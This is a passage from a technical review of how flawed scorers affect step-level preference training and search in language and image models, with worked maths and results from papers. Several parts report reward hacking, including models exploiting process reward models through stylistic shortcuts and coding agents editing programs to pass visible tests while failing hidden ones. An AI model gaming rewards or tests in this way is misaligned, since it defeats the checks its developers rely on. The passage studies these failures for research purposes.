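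In a task of placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidate actions from 5 to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy predictions, but always did with accurate ones and enough candidates. With more candidates, the chosen action was also more likely to look safe when it wasn't. In one set of saved decisions, this happened 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75.

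Across all 60 cases, however, selection still helped a little. The robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely without selection, 47.0% with 75 candidates and flawed predictions, and 49.8% with 75 candidates and accurate predictions. Khattar and colleagues highlighted particular tasks because reward hacking was serious on them. Softer selection raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of error. That is higher than strict selection achieved with accurate predictions, so either the short-term reward was itself an imperfect guide or part of the gain was chance.

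### Repeated selection

A step-by-step search chooses between candidates many times, and an early mistake may be permanent. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse how often a greedy search picks a candidate from which no continuation reaches the right answer. They assume that a score is the sum of the true value, a bounded bias and independent normal noise, and that neither the bound nor the noise level grows as the solution gets longer.

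Suppose a pool contains $N_+$ viable candidates and $N_-$ hopeless ones. Let $\gamma$ be the largest advantage of any viable candidate over any hopeless one, including bias, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The chance that the greedy choice is hopeless is at least

$$\max_a\; \Phi(a)^{N_+}\left[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{N_-}\right]$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $a$. The formula describes one way of failing: every viable candidate scores below some cutoff, and at least one hopeless candidate scores above it.

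With two viable candidates, six hopeless ones and $\gamma = 1$, the best cutoff is near $a = 0.25$. The first factor is then 0.36 and the second 0.49, so the bound is about 0.17. If every viable candidate is better than the hopeless ones by exactly one standard deviation of noise, the actual chance of failure is 0.39.

A random choice from the same pool would be hopeless 75% of the time, so even a noisy scorer is much better than none for staying on a viable path. But a scorer that is systematically wrong can be worse than random choice. If it gives the hopeless candidates scores that are on average one standard deviation higher than those of the viable ones, the greedy choice is hopeless 95% of the time.

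The risk accumulates over steps. If the failure rate is at least 17% at each of five steps, greedy search loses the right answer at least 60% of the time. Joo and Klabjan also warn that a larger pool brings in more hopeless candidates that might win by luck. But under independent normal noise, making the pool four times as large with the same mix of candidates would reduce the actual failure rate in the example from 39% to 27%. Larger pools are more dangerous when errors are systematic, as in the flaw example.

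The analysis also assumes that a dead prefix can never recover. Text prefixes are seldom dead in that strict sense, but a very low chance of success has much the same effect on a search with a limited budget.

People use search despite the risk of early mistakes because sampling whole answers can take far more computation. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a search that ranks partial answers by the model's own estimated probabilities. If the right token has a 1 in 50 chance at every position, this search can discard the right answer at least half the time, even with 156 samples per state. But sampling whole answers would produce a right answer of five tokens only about once in 312 million attempts.

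### Keeping dissimilar candidates

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep several candidates that are unlike one another, since similar pieces of text probably have similar scoring errors. From the scores $s_i$, they choose a set of $m$ candidates that maximises

$$\sum_i q_i s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} q_i q_j K_{ij}}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 for a kept candidate and 0 otherwise, $K_{ij}$ measures similarity from 0 to 1, and $B$ reflects how wrong the scorer might be. Suppose two near-identical candidates score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated one scores 0.75, and $B = 0.3$. Keeping the near-identical pair gives 1.78 − 0.60 = 1.18, while keeping the first and the unrelated one gives 1.65 − 0.42 = 1.23, so the method keeps the dissimilar pair.

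Joo and Klabjan report that their search method achieves an average relative improvement of 17–35% over a search that keeps the top scorers. In percentage points, the changes on GSM8K and MATH-500 range from −0.2 to +4.4. The AIME tests raise the relative average because solving one or two more of their 30 problems can double a low score. The paper's text and table give different figures for one of the AIME gains. In a test on 100 maths problems, adding strong noise to the scores caused a relative drop in accuracy of 12.7% for the ordinary search and 1.4% for the new one.

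The method can't help a collection loop that continues from a single candidate. With $m = 1$ the penalty is always $B$, so the rule is greedy. A loop that keeps several states at each stage, as Chain of Preference Optimization does, could use the method.

### Sampling instead of maximising

Another option is to pick high-scoring candidates more often, but not always. Particle filtering keeps several partial solutions, extends each by a step, and draws the next set at random, with higher-scoring solutions more likely to be drawn. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that process reward models are overconfident about early steps. Copies of a few partial solutions then fill nearly all of the next set, and the method drops the rest before their quality is clear.

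Their method, entropic particle filtering, flattens the draw when this happens. If the draw probabilities are $w_i$, the effective number of distinct solutions is $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. For four solutions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 1.9. At the start of a solution, the method would lower the top solution's probability from 0.7 to 0.46. The correction weakens as the solution gets longer and the scores become more informative.

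With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on 128 MATH problems from 60.2% to 66.4%, but made no difference on GSM8K. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain on MATH was under one point. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reduce the effect of overconfidence but cannot correct a signal that is consistently wrong.

Sampling can also accumulate small errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and all strings without c are equally good. If the scorer overrates states that end in "a" by 10%, sampling in proportion to the scores picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, while a greedy search picks it every time. Over 400 steps, sampling produces about ten more "a"s than the expected 200, a difference of one standard deviation, and the distortion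 keeps growing with length.

Their remedy, value-guided backtracking, is a random walk over partial outputs that can go back as well as forward:

1. Give each possible next state a weight equal to the model's probability of that step times the state's estimated value.
2. Give the previous state a weight equal to the current state's estimated value.
3. Stay put with probability one half, and otherwise move to one of these states with probability proportional to its weight.

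If the value estimates are accurate, a state's value equals the average value of its next states, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If the current state has an estimated value of 0.6 but its next states average 0.3, two thirds of the walk's moves from that state go back. Overrating a state makes the walk enter it more often but also turn back from it more often, and the two effects cancel by the time an output is complete.

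Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the final reward is exact and every estimated value is within a constant factor of the truth, the finished outputs can match the intended distribution as closely as required, whatever their length. The computation required grows roughly as the cube of the number of steps. In a code-generation test, backtracking matched the intended distribution of lengths better than ordinary value-weighted sampling did, but it did not match the distribution of data types better.

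If the final reward is simply right or wrong, using this as a continuation rule would direct feedback towards states on the model's own correct solutions. MARGE tested correct solutions as guides, with states drawn from a similar distribution, and found no advantage over random solutions. A continuation rule that is robust to scoring errors therefore may not select states that are useful for training.

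### Accurate values for the wrong policy

Steering can also fail even when every estimate is exact. Rollouts usually measure how well the ordinary model would finish from a state, but a search that selects at every step might finish far better from the same state. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which beam search fails for this reason.

In a ten-step version, the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. An output that begins with 1 earns a reward of 1/16. An output that begins with 0 earns 1 if its last five digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. An ordinary sample that begins with 0 therefore earns 1/32 on average, so the values favour beginning with 1. A beam search that keeps up to 16 partial outputs discards all those that begin with 0 and earns 1/16. If it had kept one, the values would have guided it through the last five digits to the full reward. Sampling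 outputs in proportion to their reward earns at least 1/3 on average.

The first-step label is correct for the current model, which earns more after a 1. But a greedy loop that follows these values collects almost no feedback after a 0, where the model could learn to get the last five digits right. If it learned to write each of those digits correctly 58% of the time, starting with 0 would become the better choice. Random continuation initially collects this feedback on half of its runs, although the first-step labels gradually teach the model to start with 1.

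### One scorer that both labels and steers

In these inference results, a wrong choice damages the output. Data collection instead produces labelled pairs, and the labels after a bad step may still be correct. This leaves open whether steering by a flawed score also makes the labels worse.

Suppose 10% of a model's steps contain a confident phrase, and the scorer always ranks these steps top even though they are no better than others. With four candidates per pool, about 34% of pools contain at least one such step, and one of these becomes the preferred step in the pair under either continuation rule. Random continuation then adds a randomly chosen candidate to the path, while greedy continuation adds the top-ranked one. After five steps, 41% of random paths contain the phrase, compared with 88% of greedy paths.

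The additional greedy states don't necessarily have worse labels. All candidates in a pool share the same prefix, so if the scorer overrates that prefix by a fixed amount, the error doesn't affect their ranking. The labels get worse only if the scorer becomes less able to tell good next steps from bad ones. This is a risk for a learned scorer trained on ordinary solutions, because greedy selection moves steadily away from such solutions.

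Rollouts that end in a check against a known answer are safer than a learned scorer, which may repeat the same mistake every time it scores similar text. Rollout errors come mostly from chance. Because the loop runs fresh rollouts for each new pool, it soon reveals the true value of a state that was selected by luck.

Choosing steps with a flawed scorer also affects which mistakes the data include. A greedy loop avoids errors that the scorer detects but continues from those it doesn't. The model might benefit from learning to recover from these undetected errors, but the same scorer may rate a candidate that builds on the error as highly as one that corrects it.

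Random continuation keeps scoring errors from influencing the path during collection, but not between rounds of training, because it reproduces the states the model reaches, including those that result from habits learned from wrong labels. If a round of training raises the share of steps with the confident phrase from 10% to 20%, the share of random five-step paths containing it rises from 41% to 67%.

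Developers can weaken the link between labelling and steering while still selecting among candidates. They could use a different scorer to choose the next state, or build the pair from all eight candidates but continue from the better of two drawn at random. The second option reduces the strength of selection from 1.42 to 0.56 standard deviations. They could also compare a sample of labels from random and greedy states with trusted labels to test directly whether the scorer is less accurate on greedy states.

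*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares search rules for coding agents guided by a flawed score. The agents can see tests of individual features but not the tests that combine those features. One rule expands the program with the highest visible score, another always continues from the latest program, and a third follows a single chain but keeps the best program so far. Visible scores were almost always close to perfect, but hidden-test scores were lower under every rule, by 43–48 percentage points with Claude Code. Expanding the program with the highest visible score gave Codex its best hidden-test score but gave OpenCode its largest gap between visible and hidden scores.

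This suggests that avoiding score-based selection doesn't prevent reward hacking. However, the agents also edit their programs to pass the visible tests, so they optimize for the flawed score even in the plain chain. The experiment also involves no training.

### Training on wrong labels

No published experiment appears to have corrupted a scorer by known amounts and then compared random with greedy continuation in training. The closest evidence comes from *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026), which used the same faulty answer checker both to select answers and to train a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how much of the gain from a perfect checker remained with the faulty one. The two training figures are from separate runs.

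| Fault in the checker | Gain kept when selecting from 32 answers | Gain kept in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses 10% of verdicts | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| Reverses 30% of verdicts | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| Checks only the format | almost none | 30%, 16% |

Selection is sensitive to checker errors because it depends on a few verdicts. If 5% of answers to a question are correct, choosing from 32 with a perfect checker succeeds 81% of the time. When the checker gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, picking an answer it marked correct succeeds only 32% of the time, because most of those answers are wrong.

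Training combines many verdicts. If the checker reverses a fraction $\epsilon$ of them, the average reward for an answer whose true correctness is $\eta$ (1 or 0) is

$$(1-2\epsilon)\,\eta + \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, right answers receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. Right answers still score higher, and the training method rescales rewards within each group, so the smaller difference matters little. The format check is a different problem because it consistently rewards the wrong thing.

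Preference pairs should also tolerate random reversals. With the same 10% error rate, the scorer ranks a right candidate above a wrong one 81% of the time, ties them 18% of the time and reverses them 1% of the time. In a greedy loop, random errors would therefore affect the choice of state more than they affect the labels. But Hou tested only final answers, and a poor choice of state during data collection does less harm than a wrong answer.

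A scorer can also do more harm by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate those of its own programs that a checker had accepted. Accuracy rose by 7.39 points when every accepted program was correct, but by only 3.59 when half were. Discarding three quarters of the correct programs made almost no difference as long as enough remained. Sampling four times as many candidates raised accuracy by another 1.62 points with a strict checker, but gave no measurable gain with a lenient one.

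Wrongly rejected candidates matter more when training also pushes the model away from them, as it can with GRPO or preference pairs. When Zhou and colleagues switched from imitation to GRPO, wrongly rejected programs produced a stronger training signal, which pushed the model away from correct programs.

Keeping only pairs with a large difference in score may not remove the bad labels. In a test with models that answer questions about images, *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) compared two ways of keeping 40% of the pairs. Ranking pairs by how likely the preferred answer was to be correct raised precision from 52% to 87%, while ranking them by score gap lowered it to 47%. A scorer can rate a wrong answer far above a correct one, and filtering by gap would keep those pairs first.

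A scorer's systematic errors can mislead training even when a model learns from its own samples. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on competition maths, with process reward models supplying the reward. The trained models earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems, and stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward. This kind of reinforcement learning normally samples solutions from the current model, so training on states close to on-policy did not prevent the failure.

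Nor did random continuation protect the image model that Liang and colleagues trained with a scorer they had not adapted to noise.

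## Whether the image results hold for language

Always continuing from the best candidate ruined the image model in Liang and colleagues' SPO test, while gains have been reported for several language-model methods that continue from the best step. These results conflict less than they seem to, because none of the language experiments tested random continuation, which might have produced larger gains, and because TailorPO improved the same image model while always continuing from the preferred candidate. Still, nothing like the SPO collapse has been reported for a greedy language method. The image and language settings differ in what a single step can do, where the scores come from, how often the loop selects a candidate, and how often it collects new data.

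### Small steps and steps that can fail

A single wrong line can leave a language model with almost no chance of reaching the right answer. In an image model, a denoising step only adds a little random variation around a predicted mean, so none of the candidates is likely to ruin the image. Greedy continuation therefore prevents fewer failures in an image model than in a language model.

Small steps can still add up to a large shift. Suppose the scorer always favours the same kind of change, such as more detail, and the noise at each step moves the picture in that direction by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under random continuation these movements partly cancel, and after $n$ steps their total is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Under greedy continuation the average movement per step is $m_k\sigma$, with $m_k$ the average maximum of $k$ normal draws as before. Relative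 to the ordinary spread, the drift is

$$\frac{m_k\,\sigma n}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} = m_k\sqrt{n}$$

The drift is about 4.0 standard deviations with four candidates and fifteen scored steps, as in the SPO test. For TailorPO, which uses two candidates, it is about 1.3 if the method selects only at the five steps it trains on. These estimates are rough because later denoising may shrink or magnify the drift, but they are consistent with the greedy method collapsing in the SPO test while TailorPO did not.

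Strong selection can't be the whole explanation. The self-rewarding maths method continues from the best of six candidates, which gives a drift of 3.6 standard deviations over an eight-line solution, yet its models improved. One possible reason is that correctness has a limit, while a picture can always become more detailed or saturated. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* reports that some images from SPO-trained models look cluttered with detail, even though SPO continues at random.

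### Judging unfinished work

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but most pictures have no such answer to check. Checking answers could protect language methods from a bad scorer, but it doesn't explain the improvements from Chain of Preference Optimization and the self-rewarding method, which both choose their next states by the model's own judgment of each step, without checking any answer.

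A more plausible difference between images and language is how well the scorer can judge unfinished work. Half a maths solution is still ordinary text, while a half-denoised picture is blurry. *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a scorer can rank two denoising paths differently depending on the timestep at which it compares them.

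Latent preference optimization (LPO), the method in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model*, builds its scorer from a diffusion model, which has already learned to process images at every noise level. In nearly half of the human choices in Pick-a-Pic, the source of its training data, the preferred image had a lower aesthetic score than the rejected one. If people preferred an image for its fine detail despite a worse match to the prompt, heavy noise could hide the detail and reverse the ranking. LPO therefore trained the scorer on about a third of the pairs, those in which the preferred image matched the prompt at least as well as the rejected one and was not much less attractive.

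LPO samples four candidates from the same parent and trains on the best and worst if their scores differ enough. One experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 restricted training to part of the denoising run, where timestep 950 is close to pure noise and timestep 0 is the finished image. GenEval tests whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position.

| Timesteps used for training | PickScore | ImageReward | GenEval (%) |
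|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.56 | 0.01 | 42.56 |
| 0–200 | 20.46 | −0.10 | 40.11 |
| 250–450 | 20.76 | 0.14 | 43.00 |
| 500–700 | 20.95 | 0.16 | 44.44 |
| 750–950 | 21.54 | 0.63 | 48.28 |
| 0–700 | 21.02 | 0.31 | 44.93 |
| 0–950 | 21.69 | 0.66 | 48.39 |

The five noisiest of the 20 steps produced between 87% and 98% of the full gain, depending on the measure. These are almost exactly the steps that SPO's cutoff leaves out, so SPO's limits came partly from its scorer. The comparison somewhat favours the noisy steps, because candidates differ more there and more pairs pass the threshold.

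The same results weaken the contrast between small steps and steps that can fail. Training on the noisiest steps raised the GenEval score by almost six points, while training on the last few lowered it. Late steps apparently can't do much to change which objects are in the picture. If the prompt specifies two dogs and the layout already has three, the image may be as hard to fix as a solution with a wrong line.

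GenEval results also show that random continuation did not keep SPO's scorer from distorting the model. In the LPO paper's evaluation, the SPO-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 made images that had a higher aesthetic score than the original's (5.93 against 5.47) but followed the prompt less well (40.46% against 42.56% on GenEval).

LPO's results don't show which continuation rule is better. The paper specifies how it forms pairs but not which candidate becomes the next state, and the rule can't be inferred from the loss, which is the same as SPO's. LPO's gains support using a better scorer and collecting feedback at noisier steps.

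### Selecting at every step or branching at a few

Like the branch-point methods for language models, the image method in *BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) branches at only a few steps. It starts each prompt from one noise sample and splits every path in two at four of the 20 denoising steps, which gives 16 finished images. The scorer rates only those images, and the method passes the ratings back up the tree to give each branch its own credit.

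At a split, the noise for child $b$ is

$$\xi_b = \frac{\xi_0 + s\,\eta_b}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

The siblings share the noise $\xi_0$, each child has its own noise $\eta_b$, and $s$ controls how different the siblings are. Because $\xi_0$ and $\eta_b$ are both standard normal, $\xi_b$ is too, and each child on its own is an ordinary sample from the model. The correlation between siblings' noise is $1/(1+s^2)$, or about 0.06 at the best-performing setting, $s = 4$. No branch stops early, so this tree has no greedy selection.

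Li and colleagues also checked whether branching makes the images less varied. They generated 4,096 images with branching and 4,096 with DanceGRPO, which samples each image separately, and compared the two sets using kernel inception distance (KID), which is near zero when two sets of images have similar features. KID was 0.0057 with features from the Inception image classifier and 0.00022 with features from CLIP, a model that links images and text, so the two sets were very similar overall. But this comparison doesn't show that the images within one tree are as varied as independent ones, because the full set could be varied across many prompts even if the 16 images for each prompt were similar.

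The method prunes in two ways, both after every image is finished and scored. Width pruning computes training updates only for the better child of each parent at the last split. Depth pruning skips updates at four neighbouring denoising steps, and this window moves as training proceeds. The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev, a recent image model.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Seconds per iteration |
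|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.313 | 0.227 | 1.112 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.360 | 0.234 | 1.612 | 698 |
| BranchGRPO, no pruning | 0.363 | 0.229 | 1.603 | 493 |
| BranchGRPO, width pruning | 0.364 | 0.231 | 1.609 | 314 |
| BranchGRPO, depth pruning | 0.369 | 0.235 | 1.625 | 314 |

Without pruning, branching saved time but did not clearly improve the images. HPSv2.1 rose slightly, while the other two measures fell. The abstract's figure of up to 16% improvement over DanceGRPO is hard to reconcile with the table, where the largest HPSv2.1 gain is 2.5%. The 16% figure matches the unpruned version's gain over the untrained model.

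Width pruning keeps the better child, as greedy continuation does, but it changes only which candidates the model trains on. By the time it happens, both children have become finished images and contributed to their parent's value. Pruning during generation would leave the discarded child with no descendants, so the loop would collect no feedback there. The good result for width pruning therefore doesn't contradict the SPO test.

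Li and colleagues found that branching early raised the reward faster than branching late, which fits the LPO result on noisy steps. Image models determine layout and texture at roughly the same stages in every picture, so developers can choose the branch points in advance. But a decisive step can come anywhere in a language model's solution.

These experiments don't show whether greedy selection would be safe if used at only a few steps. BranchGRPO makes fewer splits than SPO but also removes selection. TailorPO comes closer to testing the question, but it also uses fewer candidates and different scorers.

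### Fresh data and fixed data

SPO alternates between sampling and training, so a greedy version could compound its errors, because each round would select the most extreme examples of whatever the previous round had trained the model to overdo. This can't happen with a single fixed dataset. Chain of Preference Optimization collects its data before each round of training, and the self-rewarding method ran only three rounds.

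Fresh data don't always cause problems when scores influence which states are chosen. Xie and colleagues' tree search, for example, worked better with data updated during training than with a fixed dataset. BranchGRPO also collects fresh images throughout training without collapsing, though it doesn't use scores to steer generation. If repeated collection explains the SPO result, it more likely does so in combination with strong greedy selection or a poor scorer than on its own.

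An image model can also learn from states it didn't produce. In *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) create states by adding noise to finished images. At each state, they train the model towards the prediction of a preferred model and away from that of a dispreferred one. In one version, both predictions come from the same pretrained model, which gets the original prompt for the preferred prediction and a deliberately damaged prompt for the dispreferred one. The method has no candidate pool, so it needs no rule for choosing which candidate to continue from.

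Kim and colleagues report better prompt-following and visual quality than with earlier preference methods, so off-policy states alone do not ruin an image model. But diffusion models originally train on noisy versions of real images, which these states resemble. Fifteen rounds of greedy selection could lead to states unlike any in the training data of the model or the scorer.

### Diffusion language models

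Some language models generate text by denoising. They start with a row of masked positions and fill in several at a time, in any order, until the text is complete. Like image models, they work gradually, but their steps are discrete and a program can check the answer.

*d-TreeRPO* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model on a full tree. It divides generation into $H$ stages, and at each stage every unfinished text produces $B$ children. All children continue, which gives $B^H$ finished texts. A state's value is the average of its children's values, and each child's credit is its advantage over its parent.

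The main experiments used two stages and four children, giving 16 texts per problem. Two comparison arms also generated 16 texts but gave every token the final reward of its text. The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles, Countdown (a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic) and two maths tests.

| Training method | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
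|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with credit for each stage | 92.9 | 71.1 | 81.2 | 37.7 |
| Tree with final reward only | 22.4 | 38.2 | 80.4 | 35.4 |
| Independent texts with final reward only | 24.6 | 37.1 | 80.4 | 35.6 |

The tree made almost no difference until it supplied separate credit for each stage. This makes sense because a tree that keeps every child visits the same distribution of states as ordinary generation. The full method also adds a loss that makes the model more decisive, but accuracy on Sudoku was still 89.8% without it.

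Pan and colleagues also varied the shape of the tree on Sudoku. Over the first 30 batches, trees with four stages improved fastest and those with one stage slowest. The final training reward was only 0.2 with two children per state, but more than 0.9 with four or six. These tests change the number of samples as well as the shape. With four children per state, going from two stages to four raises the number of finished texts from 16 to 256 and multiplies the compute needed for generation by 8.5. Pan and colleagues did not have the resources to train the four-stage version to convergence.

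Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) do prune during generation. Their method, CAPR (cached-amortized path refinement), works as follows:

1. Generate the first half of the denoising steps once and save the result.
2. Split it into two siblings by making different random choices of tokens.
3. Track how confident and stable the model's predictions are in each sibling, and drop siblings with low scores at set points.
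4. Check the finished texts, and use a small value model to divide the final reward among blocks of text.

The program therefore uses the model's confidence to choose what to continue, but trains on checked answers. This separates two signals that a greedy loop usually combines, although a model can be confident and wrong. The stated settings keep 75% of siblings. With two siblings per split, the program must keep one or both each time, unless it pools siblings from several splits.

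On Sudoku, adding pruning to branching raised the peak training reward from 0.27 to 0.36 without the value model and from 0.53 to 0.85 with it. This is the closest thing to a test of selection during generation in a diffusion language model, and selection did not cause a collapse. However, the baseline kept every sibling instead of dropping one at random. If confident siblings succeed more often, pruning would raise the average reward of the surviving texts even if the model learned nothing. Accuracy on new puzzles would have been a better measure, but Khandelwal and Gupta report it only for the complete method.

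The complete method matched d-TreeRPO on Sudoku for answers of up to 256 tokens, scoring 93.0% against 92.9%. At 512 tokens it led by 92.7% to 80.3%. By Khandelwal and Gupta's count, the complete method needs 60% as many model evaluations per problem as d-TreeRPO, but it produces eight texts instead of 16. d-TreeRPO uses fewer evaluations per finished text, 160 against 192. The methods also have different training losses, so the lead at 512 tokens can't be attributed to pruning.

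### Which explanations hold up

An unreliable scorer is the best-supported explanation for the collapse. Bad labels damaged SPO even under random continuation, and with a scorer that could handle noise, the noisiest steps became the most useful. But nobody has shown that a better scorer would make the greedy version work. Strong selection is also a plausible cause, because TailorPO selected more gently and improved the same model.

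The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. Images can also go wrong early in ways that later steps can't repair, so small and discrete steps differ only in degree. Checkable answers can't explain all the language gains, since two of the greedy methods guided generation without them. Frequent data collection is harmless in several methods, but no language experiment has combined it with greedy selection for as long as SPO did. No experiment has compared greedy selection at every step with greedy selection at a few steps while keeping the rest of the method the same.

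The missing image experiments would take little compute. Once the scorer was ready, LPO's preference training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 took eight hours of GPU time. Researchers could repeat SPO's greedy arm with the LPO scorer, then with two candidates instead of four, with selection at only four steps, and with a single fixed dataset. Each run would need a random arm with the same settings. If the greedy model recovered only with the better scorer, the original collapse would be weak evidence about language models whose scorers can judge unfinished text. If it collapsed in every version, greedy continuation would be the likely cause, and the language methods would need the same test.
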